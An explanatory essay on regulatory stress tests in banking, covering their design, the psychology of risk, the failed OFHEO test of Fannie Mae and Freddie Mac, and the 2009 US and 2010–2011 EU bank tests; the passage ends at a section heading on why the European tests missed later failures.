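# Regulatory stress tests: how agencies use them, what they reveal about risk, and whether they suit advanced AI

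## What a regulatory stress test is

A regulatory stress test is a structured trial, run or required by a government agency, of how an organisation or a whole system of organisations would fare in a severe but plausible event. In the best-known examples, a central bank imagines a deep recession, estimates what each large bank would lose, and checks whether enough of the owners' money would remain for the bank to keep operating. Agencies also put airports, nuclear plants, hospitals and sometimes themselves through similar trials.

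*Stress Testing Governance* (Van Loo, 2022), a law review article, traces stress tests to the sixteenth century, when engineers began to work out whether a structure might break in a storm, an earthquake or a flood. Cardiologists test a patient's heart by monitoring it while the patient keeps up with a treadmill at increasing speed. Banks took up the practice in the early 1990s, when managers of trading desks began to check how a repeat of a shock such as the 1987 stock market crash would affect their portfolios (Dent, Westwood and Segoviano, *Stress testing of banks*, 2016). In 1999 the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank built stress tests into their reviews of national financial systems. Supervisors' tests rarely changed policy before the financial crisis of 2007–2009, but they have since become a routine way to judge how much capital banks need.

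A regulator can't bankrupt a bank to find out how much it can withstand, the way an engineer can load a girder until it gives way. A regulatory stress test uses a hypothetical event instead, so its result depends on the reasoning that leads from that event to the outcome.

Van Loo uses the term "stress test" broadly, for any simulation that "aims to assess critical breaking points by subjecting the organization to extreme conditions". This includes the Pentagon's war games and the full-scale emergency exercise that the US Federal Aviation Administration requires major airports to hold at least once every three years. The simulated threats are ones that leave too little time to act once they arrive. Most legal scholars use the term only for banks. The drawback of the broad usage is that it puts a calculation of loan losses and an airport emergency exercise under one name, even though evidence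 that one works is not evidence that the other does. The broad usage is still worthwhile because the two have the same parts and can therefore be compared.

### The six parts

The parts of a regulatory stress test are the body tested, the scenario, the method that turns the scenario into an outcome, the threshold, the consequence, and whatever the agency publishes.

A regulatory stress test can cover one firm, a sector or an agency. In 2016 the Bank of England tested seven banks that accounted for about 80 percent of bank lending to UK households and businesses. Around the same time, New Zealand's central bank tested only the five largest lenders to dairy farmers against a long slump in milk prices and a sharp fall in the value of dairy land.

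The dairy test also shows how narrow a scenario can be. Most bank scenarios are broader and set out a path, usually over two or three years, for unemployment, output, house prices and share prices together. The usual standard is "severe but plausible". The glossary in the Basel Committee's *Supervisory and bank stress testing* (2017), a survey by the international body of bank supervisors, treats plausibility as covering both how likely a scenario is and whether its parts fit together. A scenario that combines the worst value of every variable may therefore be implausible because its parts don't fit together.

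For a bank, the method is a chain of equations. Higher unemployment means more missed mortgage payments, and lower house prices mean that the bank recovers less from each default. When the equations are the regulator's own, they are called a supervisory model. Some choices in the method only look technical, such as whether to assume a "static" balance sheet, where the bank neither grows nor shrinks during the recession, or a "dynamic" one. A bank with a dynamic balance sheet may cut its lending, which helps its own result but makes the recession worse for everyone else. In a role-played exercise, the method is to have people make decisions while others watch.

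The threshold is the level of performance below which the tested body counts as too weak. Bank supervisors call it the hurdle rate and can set it at or above the legal minimum. Dent and colleagues point out that a test's severity depends on both the scenario and the hurdle, so a harsh scenario with a low hurdle can be an easy test.

The consequences of a stress test range from none to an order to raise money. The Basel Committee's *Stress testing* (2026), the guidelines now in force, mentions demands for more capital, less risk and better risk management. In the United States, the Federal Reserve uses the projected fall in each large bank's capital to help set the bank's stress capital buffer, which is part of its capital requirement.

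Authorities vary in how much they publish. In the Basel Committee's survey, which covered 31 authorities in 23 countries, many released results for the banking system as a whole, a sizeable minority released nothing, and very few gave details for individual banks. Authorities disagreed about whether to publish bank-by-bank figures, which can restore confidence in a crisis but can also lead managers to focus on public relations instead of fixing the weaknesses the test found.

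### Capital and the CET1 ratio

Most bank stress tests produce a single number based on the bank's capital. Capital is roughly what a bank's assets are worth minus what it owes. When loans go bad, capital takes the loss before depositors and other creditors do. The highest-quality capital is common equity tier 1 (CET1), which consists mainly of shareholders' money and retained profits.

Regulators compare a bank's capital with its risk-weighted assets, which are the sum of its assets after each is multiplied by a weight that rises with its assumed riskiness. Suppose the weight is 100 percent for business loans and 50 percent for mortgages. A bank with 60 of business loans and 80 of mortgages has 140 of loans but 60 + 40 = 100 of risk-weighted assets. If it has 12 of CET1 capital, its CET1 ratio is 12 percent.

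Now put it through a recession in which it loses 6 on its loans and earns 3 from its ordinary business:

(12 − 6 + 3) / 100 = 9 percent

The international minimum is 4.5 percent, so the bank passes comfortably. Risk-weighted assets, the denominator, can change too. In a recession, even loans that borrowers are still repaying become riskier, and the rules then require more capital against them. If risk-weighted assets rose to 120, the same 9 of capital would give a ratio of 7.5 percent.

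The ratio does not show whether the bank could find the cash if a large share of its depositors wanted their money in the same week. That depends on its liquidity, which needs a separate test. In a January 2025 speech, a Bank of England official conceded that Credit Suisse, the Swiss bank that collapsed in 2023, had passed many stress tests and did not fail for lack of capital.

### Forecasts, inspections and value-at-risk

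A forecast estimates what will probably happen, while a stress test estimates what would follow if something improbable did. Supervisors often run a baseline scenario, which is their real forecast, alongside the adverse one for comparison. The Toronto Centre's *Supervision of Stress Testing by Financial Institutions* (2024), a guide for supervisors, warns against mistaking a stress test for a central forecast. Anyone can check a forecast once the year is over, but if the imagined recession never comes, nobody can check the 9 percent in the example above against real results, so a bad model can stay in use for years.

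Inspectors check whether a firm is following existing rules. Van Loo objects to relying on inspection alone because inspectors will miss risks that the rule writers overlooked. A stress test will likewise miss risks overlooked by the people who wrote its scenario, though they can write a different one the next year.

Of the related methods, value-at-risk is the closest to a stress test and the easiest to confuse with one. It is the loss that a portfolio should not exceed on, say, 99 days out of 100, judging by past price movements. Haldane (2009), in *Why banks failed the stress test*, a speech he gave as a Bank of England director, traces its rise to the 1987 crash and to Dennis Weatherstone, then chairman of JP Morgan. Weatherstone wanted a single "4:15 Report" on how much the bank could lose if the next day turned out fairly bad. To calculate value-at-risk, an analyst chooses a probability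 and works out the corresponding loss, whereas in a stress test the analyst works out the loss from a chosen event, often without giving that event a probability. Value-at-risk does not show how much the portfolio could lose on the remaining one day in 100, and the losses that ruin banks occur on those days.

In August 2007 the finance chief of Goldman Sachs reported "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Haldane calculated that, under a normal distribution, a daily loss of even 7.26 standard deviations should occur about once in the age of the universe. The simpler explanation was that the models were wrong because banks had fitted them to data from an unusually calm decade.

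The stress tests of the time also relied on data from a calm period. UK supervisors had banks simulate a shock of the size that comes once in 25 years. In the 25 years before 2007, the worst result for economic growth was a fall of 1.4 percent, whereas the average 1-in-25-year shock over the long historical record was a fall of 3.8 percent. Replacing a probability with a scenario therefore does not solve the problem if the scenario is based only on recent data.

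### Kinds of test

Tests differ first in who does the work. A bank knows its own loans in more detail than any supervisor, while a supervisor who runs the numbers gets results that are comparable across banks. Many authorities mix the two. The Bank of England has usually combined the banks' own projections with its modelling and judgement, but in 2024 it ran a test entirely at its own desks, which let it try two scenarios instead of one. (The jargon is unreliable here: "bottom-up" means a test run by the firm in some countries and a test built from detailed data in others.)

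Firms that design their own stress tests have reasons to make them mild. Haldane describes a seminar before the financial crisis at which officials asked bankers why the stresses they tested were so modest. One participant explained that nobody had any incentive to show management a severe one, because in a shock that bad the staff would lose their bonuses and perhaps their jobs, and the authorities would have to rescue the bank anyway. This is a single anecdote, but the same incentive would exist in any industry that expects a rescue.

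Stress tests also differ in whether they have a pass mark. Exploratory tests have no pass mark and no automatic consequences, and regulators use them to learn how a risk spreads. The Bank of England published the results of one on climate change in 2022, and *Feeling Stressed?* (Pantos, 2025), a review of UK practice, lists others on liquidity, cyber risk and the financial system as a whole. Without a pass mark, a firm has less reason to slant its answers, but probably also less reason to fix the weaknesses it finds.

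In a reverse stress test, the analyst starts from failure and works back to the events that could cause it. The bank in the example, with the same income and risk-weighted assets, would reach the 4.5 percent failure line with losses of 10.5. The useful part is finding which combinations of defaults could add up to that amount. In 2020, during the pandemic, the Bank of England worked out how much worse the economy would have to get before banks lost as much capital as in its 2019 test. Two-thirds of the 54 banks in the Basel Committee's survey ran their own reverse tests.

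System-wide tests cover many kinds of firm at once and feed the firms' reactions back into the scenario. If one fund sells bonds to raise cash, their price drops and another fund may have to sell as well. A test that examines each firm separately can miss the second sale.

Finally, in an exercise, officials or staff role-play an emergency and make the decisions they would face in a real one. Van Loo compares exercises to a treadmill test and an agency's statistical projections to a blood test, which is valuable but doesn't show how the body behaves under strain. Although he doesn't draw this conclusion, his analogy puts a supervisor's calculation of a bank's losses from data on file closer to the blood test, because nobody at the bank decides anything. A good result shows that the bank had enough capital on the day of the calculation, but not that its managers would act sensibly in a panic.

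### The psychological case

The usual argument for an agency to run a stress test, rather than simply write down its risks and plan for them, comes from psychology. Tversky and Kahneman argued in *Availability* (1973) that people judge how likely an event is by how easily examples or stories of it come to mind, which they called the availability heuristic. If no reasonable story leads to the event, people take it to be impossible or nearly so. The paper cites a study of flood plains in which managers treated the worst recent flood as the upper limit of what they needed to worry about. Haldane calls the financial version disaster myopia. The longer ago the last crisis was, the lower the odds people put on another, until they eventually treat the odds as zero.

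Lucky escapes can make this worse. On several space shuttle launches, NASA's engineers saw insulating foam break off the external fuel tank, and once it damaged a wing. Because no shuttle crashed, they came to regard the foam as less dangerous than they first thought. In 2003, a piece of foam punctured the wing of the shuttle *Columbia*, and seven people died.

Dillon and Tinsley tested the pattern on students and on NASA employees and contractors in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). Participants rated a project manager whose mission had succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck. They rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one. In further experiments, people who knew of a near miss went on to make riskier choices than people who did not. They felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure, so better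 statistics may not fix complacency.

Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that the effect depends on how people interpret the event. Those who saw the event as a disaster that did not occur took more risk afterwards, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. The pattern held for hurricane evacuation, Caribbean cruises and deep-water drilling.

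Evidence from outside the laboratory is weaker. De Wolf, Robinson and colleagues (2024), in *Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian*, surveyed 871 Florida residents as the storm approached in 2019, and surveyed 255 of them again some months after it had missed the state. Those residents were less worried the second time, but most people would worry less once the storm had gone, and the study had no comparison group that had been hit. Researchers at Stanford University (2024) also found that residents' sense of personal risk declined over time after hurricanes, and that people were more willing to assemble an emergency kit than to buy flood insurance. If alarm fades like this, stress tests will need to be repeated.

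Van Loo argues that a simulation supplies the missing experience. People who have lived through a mock disaster should find the real one easier to imagine when they next draw up a budget. Laboratory work on gambling complicates this argument. In the usual experiment, according to *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, some people learn the odds by clicking buttons that pay out at random, others read the odds, and researchers compare their choices. According to Ludvig and Spetch's summary in *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins* (2011), people give rare outcomes too much weight when they read about them and too little when they learn from experience. On that evidence, a well-written report might achieve some of what an exercise does. An exercise that ends smoothly may even leave people feeling as safe as a near miss does, unless whoever leads the discussion afterwards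 dwells on how close it came to disaster.

Tversky and Kahneman also warn that a compelling scenario can stop people from thinking of others, particularly those that end differently. An agency that rehearses the same recession or hurricane every year may get very good at handling it but worse at imagining other scenarios.

There is little proof that stress tests make organisations safer. The best evidence concerns individuals, such as pilots who train in simulators or student nurses who practise on virtual patients whose condition suddenly worsens. Van Loo, who wants outsiders to oversee agencies' exercises, admits that the direct evidence for expanding them is limited. Crises are rare, each unfolds differently, and nobody can know what would have happened without the test. He therefore calls his recommendations "working hypotheses", and notes that builders and cardiologists also adopted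 stress tests on common sense, before they had statistics to support them. However, they could then learn from many bridges and patients, while an agency that prepares for a pandemic may face only one in a generation.

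## The test of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac before 2008

Before the financial crisis, US regulators had only once tied a financial company's required capital to a stress test. Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, call it "a spectacular failure". The test covered Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that buy home loans from lenders and either keep them or guarantee securities backed by them. They charge a fee for the guarantee, which pays investors if the borrowers don't. By June 2008 the two companies owned or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of US mortgages. Investors assumed that the government would rescue the companies in a crisis, although no law required it to.

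In 1992 Congress created a regulator for the two companies, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), and gave it two capital rules to enforce. The first required each company to hold capital of at least 2.5 percent of its assets plus 0.45 percent of the mortgages it guaranteed. The second required enough capital to survive ten years of severe economic conditions, plus another 30 percent of that amount to cover bad management and operational failures. OFHEO took almost a decade to turn the second rule into a working test. It published the details in September 2001 and began grading the companies on the test a year later.

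### How the test worked

Congress had told OFHEO to base the test's mortgage losses on the worst regional losses on record, covering at least two years and adjoining areas with at least 5 percent of the US population. OFHEO's *Risk-Based Capital* (2001), the final regulation, identified these as the losses on loans made in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma in 1983 and 1984. Within ten years, 14.9 percent of those loans had defaulted, at an average loss of 63.3 percent of the balance, so lenders lost 9.4 percent of the money (0.149 × 0.633). The test also assumed that house prices across the country would follow the path they had taken in that part of the South from 1984 to 1993, rising 2 percent over the first ten quarters before falling to 11 percent below their peak.

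The law set the path of interest rates. The yield on ten-year government bonds rose or fell in equal monthly steps for a year, then stayed at its new level for nine more years. The yield could change by up to six percentage points, but it could not fall below half its recent average or rise above 175 percent of it. When rates were low, these limits made the shock much smaller. In the test for March 2008, the yield fell to 2.11 percent in one scenario and rose to 7.38 percent in the other. OFHEO ran both scenarios and used whichever required more capital.

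A statistical model then estimated how many borrowers in each group of loans would default, repay early or keep paying. The main inputs for defaults were the age of the loan, its original size relative to the value of the home (the loan-to-value ratio), the chance that the borrower now owed more than the home was worth, and whether the owner lived there. OFHEO used a sample of loans made between 1979 and 1997 to set the weight of each input. It then adjusted the results to be closer to the losses in the four benchmark states.

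OFHEO used these estimates to project each company's capital month by month. Suppose a company starts with $10 billion and, in the worst month, its capital falls to $1 billion in today's money. It could have survived with $9 billion, so its requirement is $9 billion plus 30 percent, or $11.7 billion. The company fails the test because of the extra 30 percent, even though its capital lasts all ten years.

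The test also assumed that the companies would do no new business, apart from buying mortgages they had already agreed to buy. The 1992 law required this at first. OFHEO could have changed the assumption after four years, but in 2002 Congress's auditors advised against it because they said any assumption about future lending would be speculative.

### The final verdicts

When OFHEO (2002) announced the first results, its director called the test "a state-of-the-art capital standard", and the agency promised that it would give early warning of trouble. That year the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Jonathan Orszag and Peter Orszag concluded that, if the companies met the standard, their risk of insolvency was "effectively zero". Both companies reported more capital than the test required in all 24 quarters in which it applied. (Fannie Mae's early accounts turned out to be wrong. On the corrected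 figures it had less than the fixed minimum in 2002 and 2003, and only just met the stress-test requirement in 2003.)

The results for the last three quarters, as published by OFHEO (2008) and its successor, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), were as follows, in billions of dollars:

| Date | Company | Required by the test | Actual capital | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2007 | Fannie Mae | 24.7 | 48.7 | 24.0 |
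| | Freddie Mac | 14.1 | 40.9 | 26.8 |
| 31 March 2008 | Fannie Mae | 23.1 | 47.7 | 24.6 |
| | Freddie Mac | 26.1 | 42.2 | 16.1 |
| 30 June 2008 | Fannie Mae | 36.3 | 55.6 | 19.3 |
| | Freddie Mac | 20.1 | 42.9 | 22.8 |

Each company's requirement fell in one of these quarters even though the housing bust was worsening. Fannie Mae's fell in early 2008 mainly because cuts to its dividend and administrative costs outweighed the rise in its expected mortgage losses.

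OFHEO classified both companies as adequately capitalised for December and March. On 22 August, FHFA proposed the same classification for June in a letter to Freddie Mac (Dickerson, 2008). The government took control of both companies over the weekend of 6–7 September. FHFA then used its discretion to classify them as undercapitalised as of 30 June, although it confirmed that they had met every capital requirement on that date. The US Treasury eventually put $187.5 billion into the companies.

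One of FHFA's reasons was that the companies could no longer raise capital or borrow on normal terms. The test could not have revealed this problem because its model had a company issue new debt whenever it ran short of cash, at rates based on its borrowing costs over the previous two years.

### Why the model missed the losses

Frame and colleagues examined the 30-year fixed-rate mortgages that made up about three-quarters of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's business. The companies had not released data on individual loans at the time, so the researchers used a commercial database of mortgage records that showed which loans the companies had acquired. They checked that its averages were close to the regulator's figures.

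They compared three versions of the default model: the one OFHEO published, that model re-estimated every quarter on the latest seven years of data, and a re-estimated model with extra variables such as credit scores and local unemployment. To separate errors in the model from errors in the scenario, they first gave each version the house prices and interest rates that actually followed. Even with these inputs, OFHEO's model predicted only a fraction of the defaults. The comparison below also includes the test's house-price scenario.

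| | OFHEO's test | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Two-year default rate, end of 2007 | about 0.5% | about 2.0% |
| Two-year default rate, 2008 | about 0.5% | about 2.5% |
| House prices at the start of the scenario | rising slightly for ten quarters | falling |
| Total fall in house prices from their peak | 11% | almost 18% |

Re-estimating the model roughly halved its errors after 2006. OFHEO had never done this, although both lending and the way loans went bad had changed since the 1990s. In data from before 2000, a loan for more than 90 percent of a home's value was about four times as likely to default as one for less than 60 percent. By the end of 2008, it was 16 times as likely.

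There is weaker evidence for blaming a new kind of reckless loan that was missing from the old model's data. The companies did buy more loans with little proof of the borrower's income, and credit scores slipped, but the overall decline in standards was modest. Adding credit scores and documentation to the model barely improved its forecasts. Adding unemployment and house prices measured at a more local level helped more.

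Frame and colleagues next ran all three versions of the model through OFHEO's own ten-year scenario. For the quarter of the government takeover, the published model projected losses of 0.51 percent of loan balances, the re-estimated model 1.7 percent, and the model with extra variables 3.7 percent. The fixed minimum capital requirement for guarantees was 0.45 percent. The published model's projected losses did not exceed that level until the quarter of the takeover, while the re-estimated model's exceeded it in the last quarter of 2007.

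If fixed-rate loans made up three-quarters of the $5.2 trillion, the published model's projection comes to about $20 billion and the most detailed model's to about $144 billion. Between 2008 and 2010, the companies lost $181 billion of capital on their guarantees of single-family mortgages. The projections leave out other kinds of loan and subtract years of fee income, so they are not strictly comparable with the actual loss, but they give a rough idea of how large the error was.

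The mild scenario delayed the warning further. When Frame and colleagues replaced OFHEO's house prices with those of the actual bust, the most detailed model showed losses above the fixed minimum in the third quarter of 2006, two years before the takeover. They criticize the scenario's ten quarters of rising prices, because new loans are especially likely to default in their first few years. They do not blame OFHEO for failing to imagine an 18 percent fall, which had no precedent in the national price index, and they add that a test harsh enough to rule out any failure might not be worthwhile.

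Even with both repairs, the test would have shown little wrong before the housing market turned. Taken literally, its results implied that the companies could have survived the same bust two years earlier with no capital at all. Frame and colleagues find this implausible and attribute it to the test's assumption that the companies would take on no new business. More than half of the companies' loans that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007, so a test run in 2005 could not have included them. A warning in late 2006 could also have made the crisis worse, because the companies might have had to cut lending to raise their capital ratios quickly, just as house prices began to fall.

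### A model written into a public rule

The 1992 law required OFHEO to invite public comment on the test and to describe it in enough detail for anyone with the data to run it. OFHEO's acting director told Congress in 1999 that "the model can't be a black box". OFHEO therefore printed every equation and parameter in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. To change the weight on a single variable, it would have had to amend a regulation, which normally meant publishing a proposal, waiting for comments and answering them. OFHEO proposed most of the test's details in April 1999, extended the comment deadline twice, to March 2000, and heard from 48 parties, including both companies.

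This slowed changes but didn't prevent them. OFHEO amended the rule twice in the spring of 2002 and made technical changes in 2006, but it never re-estimated the default model. Frame and colleagues suspect that politics also contributed to the delay. OFHEO depended on Congress for its annual budget, and the companies spent $172.4 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007. One provision in OFHEO's 2005 budget held back its money until its director was replaced. A single case can't show how much of the delay came from publishing the model and how much from the regulator's weakness, so it is only limited evidence in the current dispute over publishing the Federal Reserve's models.

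Because the test was published, the companies could also work out how a deal would change their requirement before they made it. Both had copies of the test and, according to OFHEO, had built it into their business processes. In the three years after the 1999 proposal, the face value of Fannie Mae's derivatives rose by 172 percent and that of Freddie Mac's by 248 percent. OFHEO welcomed the increase because derivatives that protect against changes in interest rates reduce a real risk as well as the requirement.

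The companies could also have used this knowledge to find risks the test ignored. For example, the test treated a loan without proof of income the same as an otherwise identical loan with full documentation. Frame and colleagues argue that disclosure would have allowed the companies to take on more of these risks, but they measured only how outdated the model was, not whether the companies gamed it. Gaming may not have mattered much, because the fixed minimum was usually higher than the stress-test requirement, so a company had little to gain by lowering the latter. But the stress-test requirement may have been low partly because the companies had already arranged their business around it.

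### False comfort elsewhere

Regulators with newer models and more freedom to change them did no better. In *Stress-testing macro stress testing*, Borio, Drehmann and Tsatsaronis (2012) reviewed tests of whole banking systems for the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks. They knew of no test that had detected the growing weakness before the crisis, and they concluded that the tests had created "a false sense of security". On 19 August 2008, the International Monetary Fund reported that stress tests suggested Iceland's banking system was resilient, but the country's three largest banks collapsed that October.

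Like Haldane, they blame models fitted to calm years. In such years a slightly larger shock does slightly more damage, whereas in a crisis losses force banks to sell assets and cut lending, which causes further losses. A model that omits this spiral predicts serious damage only if the tester assumes an enormous shock, which bankers then dismiss as unrealistic. Real crises can start without one, and across 43 banking crises in 30 countries, the trouble generally began before output had fallen much. *Macro stress tests and crises* (Alfaro and Drehmann, 2009) had compared simple stress tests with past crises and found that most scenarios based on historical data were too mild unless the economy was already weak.

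A boom also makes banks look healthier than they are. Rising prices increase the value of collateral and hold down defaults, so measured risk is lowest when the danger is greatest. In its first results, OFHEO noted that a typical 1998 loan for 95 percent of a home's value had fallen to 72 percent of the home's value by March 2002, mostly because house prices had risen, and counted this as a reason for the low risk of default. When prices fell, the average loan on the companies' books rose from 55 percent of the home's value in 2006 to more than 75 percent in 2009.

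New financial products make the problem worse because they have no bad years on record. Borio and colleagues reconstructed a common pre-crisis test that treated loan-backed securities like corporate bonds with the same credit rating. They assumed the highest default rates ever recorded for such bonds and price falls three times as large as in the worst year since 1990. Actual losses were still much worse than the test projected for every rating except the highest.

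Frequent updating would therefore have only partly fixed OFHEO's stale model. The re-estimated model in Frame and colleagues' study did produce higher forecasts as the housing bust began, but with a lag, because it relied on defaults that had already happened. Borio and colleagues suggest also watching for unusually fast growth in credit and property prices, and making the tests harsher when it appears. They still doubt that stress tests can give reliable warning in calm times.

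They are more hopeful about tests run once a crisis has started. By then the weak spots are visible, a severe scenario no longer seems far-fetched, and bankers are readier to listen. A test can then help show how much capital the banks need and which of them cannot be saved. But it needs a backstop, meaning public money or powers ready to repair the weaknesses it finds. Without one, investors would suspect that the authorities had made the test easy so that they would not have to act on the results. Even in calm times, a test can get economists, supervisors and bank risk managers working on the same problem and expose gaps in their data.

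## The 2009 US bank test and the first European tests

In the spring of 2009, during the financial crisis, the United States ran a bank stress test with a government backstop. The Treasury had already put capital into many banks, but investors still didn't trust the banks' figures. Barr (2025), a Federal Reserve governor who was at the Treasury in 2009, recalled in the speech *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* that many large banks could not credibly estimate their future mortgage losses, so investors assumed the worst and drove down the banks' share prices.

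The federal bank regulators responded by testing 19 companies at once, in the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program (SCAP). The group included every US-owned banking company with more than $100 billion of assets. The 19 companies held two-thirds of the assets in the US banking system and more than half of the loans. Among them were Bank of America and Citigroup, as well as American Express, the insurer MetLife and the car lender GMAC.

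### How the US test worked

The design paper, *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (Federal Reserve, 2009), describes two scenarios. The baseline was the average of professional forecasts in February 2009, and the "more adverse" scenario was a longer and deeper recession.

| | Baseline, 2009 | Baseline, 2010 | More adverse, 2009 | More adverse, 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | −2.0% | 2.1% | −3.3% | 0.5% |
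| Average unemployment | 8.4% | 8.8% | 8.9% | 10.3% |
| Change in house prices | −14% | −4% | −22% | −7% |

The regulators used forecasters' past errors to estimate that unemployment had about a 10 percent chance of reaching the adverse level in 2010. The scenario was therefore harsh but well short of a worst case. Unemployment averaged 9.3 percent in 2009, above the adverse scenario, and 9.6 percent in 2010, below it.

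The banks made the first estimate of their losses for 2009 and 2010. The regulators gave them a range of loss rates for each kind of loan. In the adverse scenario, these rates were 3 to 4 percent for the safest mortgages, 21 to 28 percent for subprime mortgages and 18 to 20 percent for credit cards. A bank could use a different rate if it had evidence to support one. The five companies with the largest trading businesses also estimated what they would lose if the market shocks of late 2008 happened again. Each bank then projected how much income it would have available to absorb its losses.

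More than 150 supervisors, examiners and economists spent about two months checking these figures. After comparing the banks with one another, asking for more data and making their own estimates, the regulators set the final numbers themselves.

To pass, a bank had to end 2010 with common equity of at least 4 percent of its risk-weighted assets and Tier 1 capital of at least 6 percent. The common equity measure was an early version of today's CET1. Tier 1 is broader and also includes preferred shares, whose owners receive a fixed dividend and take losses only after the owners of common shares.

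The sum for Regions, a bank based in Alabama, shows how this worked. Regions began with $7.6 billion of common equity. The regulators projected losses of $9.2 billion and income of $3.3 billion:

7.6 − 9.2 + 3.3 = 1.7

Regions had $116.3 billion of risk-weighted assets, so it needed to hold about $4.7 billion of capital to meet the 4 percent requirement, and it was about $3 billion short. The official shortfall, which also allowed for tax and dividends on preferred shares, was $2.9 billion.

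The Federal Reserve (2009) published the results under the same title on 7 May. In the adverse scenario, the 19 companies would lose $599.2 billion over two years. They would lose 9.1 percent of their loans, a higher rate than US banks had suffered in the worst years of the 1930s. The table gives some of the individual results, in billions of dollars:

| Company | Projected losses | Extra common equity needed, end of 2008 | Still needed in May 2009 |
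|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of America | 136.6 | 46.5 | 33.9 |
| Citigroup | 104.7 | 92.6 | 5.5 |
| JPMorgan Chase | 97.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Wells Fargo | 86.1 | 17.3 | 13.7 |
| GMAC | 9.2 | 6.7 | 11.5 |
| All 19 companies | 599.2 | 185.0 | 74.6 |

JPMorgan Chase faced almost the same losses as Citigroup but needed no new capital, largely because it started with $87 billion of common equity against Citigroup's $22.9 billion.

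Ten companies fell short. The total capital they needed dropped from $185 billion to about $75 billion because the regulators gave them credit for steps they had taken since December and for better profits than expected in early 2009. Citigroup accounted for $87.1 billion of the drop, partly by exchanging preferred shares for common shares. The exchange brought in no new money but made the owners of those shares the first to bear losses.

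The ten companies had until 8 June to submit a plan for raising the capital and until early November to carry it out. According to the US Treasury, they also had to review whether their managers and directors had the expertise for the job. Nine raised the money privately, and GMAC needed more money from the government.

### The backstop

US regulators normally keep the results of bank examinations secret. Judge (2020), in *Stress Testing During Times of War*, calls the decision to publish the 2009 results a gamble, and argues that regulators could take it only because they were able to fix whatever problems they found. If regulators can't fix a large capital shortfall, publishing it could start a run on the bank.

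The Treasury could provide capital to banks because Congress had authorised $700 billion for it in October 2008, after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. On 25 February 2009, as the test began, the Treasury published its terms for providing this capital. A bank that fell short in the test had to raise the missing capital from investors or, if it couldn't, take it from the Treasury. In a later essay on what AI testing could learn from banking, *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, Judge describes the Treasury's money as critical to the test's rigour and credibility.

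Bank shares recovered after the results came out. The cost of insuring the large banks' debt against default returned to its level before the worst of the crisis, although lending took longer to recover. It is hard to say how much of this the test caused. By January 2009 the Treasury had already spent $294 billion, most of it on capital for banks, and another agency was guaranteeing the banks' new debt. Judge accepts that nobody can cleanly separate the effect of the information from that of the new capital. Investors may also have cared less about the numbers than about the government's promise not to let any of the 19 banks run out of capital.

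A legislature must approve a backstop this large, and legislatures are slow to act. Congress acted only after Lehman's failure had caused a panic. Judge proposes letting regulators guarantee financial firms' debts for a limited time, leaving elected officials to decide later which firms should receive capital. But firms may take more risks if they expect a rescue.

### The European tests of 2010 and 2011

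The European Union ran a similar test in July 2010, shortly after other governments had to rescue Greece. The Committee of European Banking Supervisors (CEBS), a group of national regulators, coordinated the test. Its successor, the European Banking Authority (EBA), ran the next one in 2011.

| | US, 2009 | EU, 2010 | EU, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks tested | 19 | 91 | 91 (results for 90) |
| Threshold | 6% Tier 1 and 4% common equity | 6% Tier 1 | 5% Core Tier 1 |
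| Banks below it | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| Capital still needed | $75 billion | €3.5 billion | €2.5 billion |

The seven banks that failed the 2010 test were five Spanish savings banks, Germany's Hypo Real Estate and the Agricultural Bank of Greece, according to *EU bank stress tests*, a note from the Bank for International Settlements. Retail Banker International's *Just 7 of 91 European banks failed* listed Allied Irish Banks among those that narrowly passed. Four months later, the cost of saving its banks forced Ireland to ask the EU and the International Monetary Fund for rescue loans.

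The small shortfall in 2011 is partly misleading. Based on their accounts for the end of 2010, 20 banks fell below the threshold, with a combined shortfall of €26.8 billion, according to the European Banking Authority's *2011 EU-Wide Stress Test Aggregate Report* (2011). The EBA then counted about €50 billion of capital that banks had raised, or received from governments, in the first four months of 2011. The approaching deadline had pushed some banks to raise capital, so the test strengthened them before the results were published.

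It still missed the next bank to fail, Dexia, a Belgian and French bank that specialised in lending to local governments. On 15 July the National Bank of Belgium's *KBC Bank and Dexia Capital Update* reported that Dexia's capital ratio would fall from 12.1 to 10.4 percent in the adverse scenario, still more than twice the threshold. Less than three months later, Belgium bought Dexia's Belgian arm and joined France and Luxembourg in guaranteeing up to €90 billion of the group's borrowing. The Mail & Guardian's *And the first bailout goes to … Dexia* (2011) reported that Dexia had €3.4 billion at stake in Greece and that other banks had stopped lending it enough to keep going.

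The European Commission answered that the test had been sound but conditions had worsened since July, according to Agence Europe's *Commission defends stress tests amidst concerns about Dexia* (2011). Government debt markets had deteriorated, but investors had feared this for over a year, and a stress test is supposed to show how banks would cope if conditions worsened.

Other banks that had passed needed help later. The European Court of Auditors (2014), in *European banking supervision taking shape*, listed several of them:

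- Bankia, a large Spanish bank, kept a ratio of 5.4 percent in the adverse scenario. In May 2012 it asked for €19 billion and restated its 2011 profit of €309 million as a loss of €4.3 billion.
- SNS Bank in the Netherlands kept a ratio of 7 percent. The Dutch government nationalised it in early 2013 after heavy losses on property.
- The two largest Slovenian banks showed no shortfall in 2011. At the end of 2013 their government had to give them about €2.4 billion.

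### Why the European tests missed these failures

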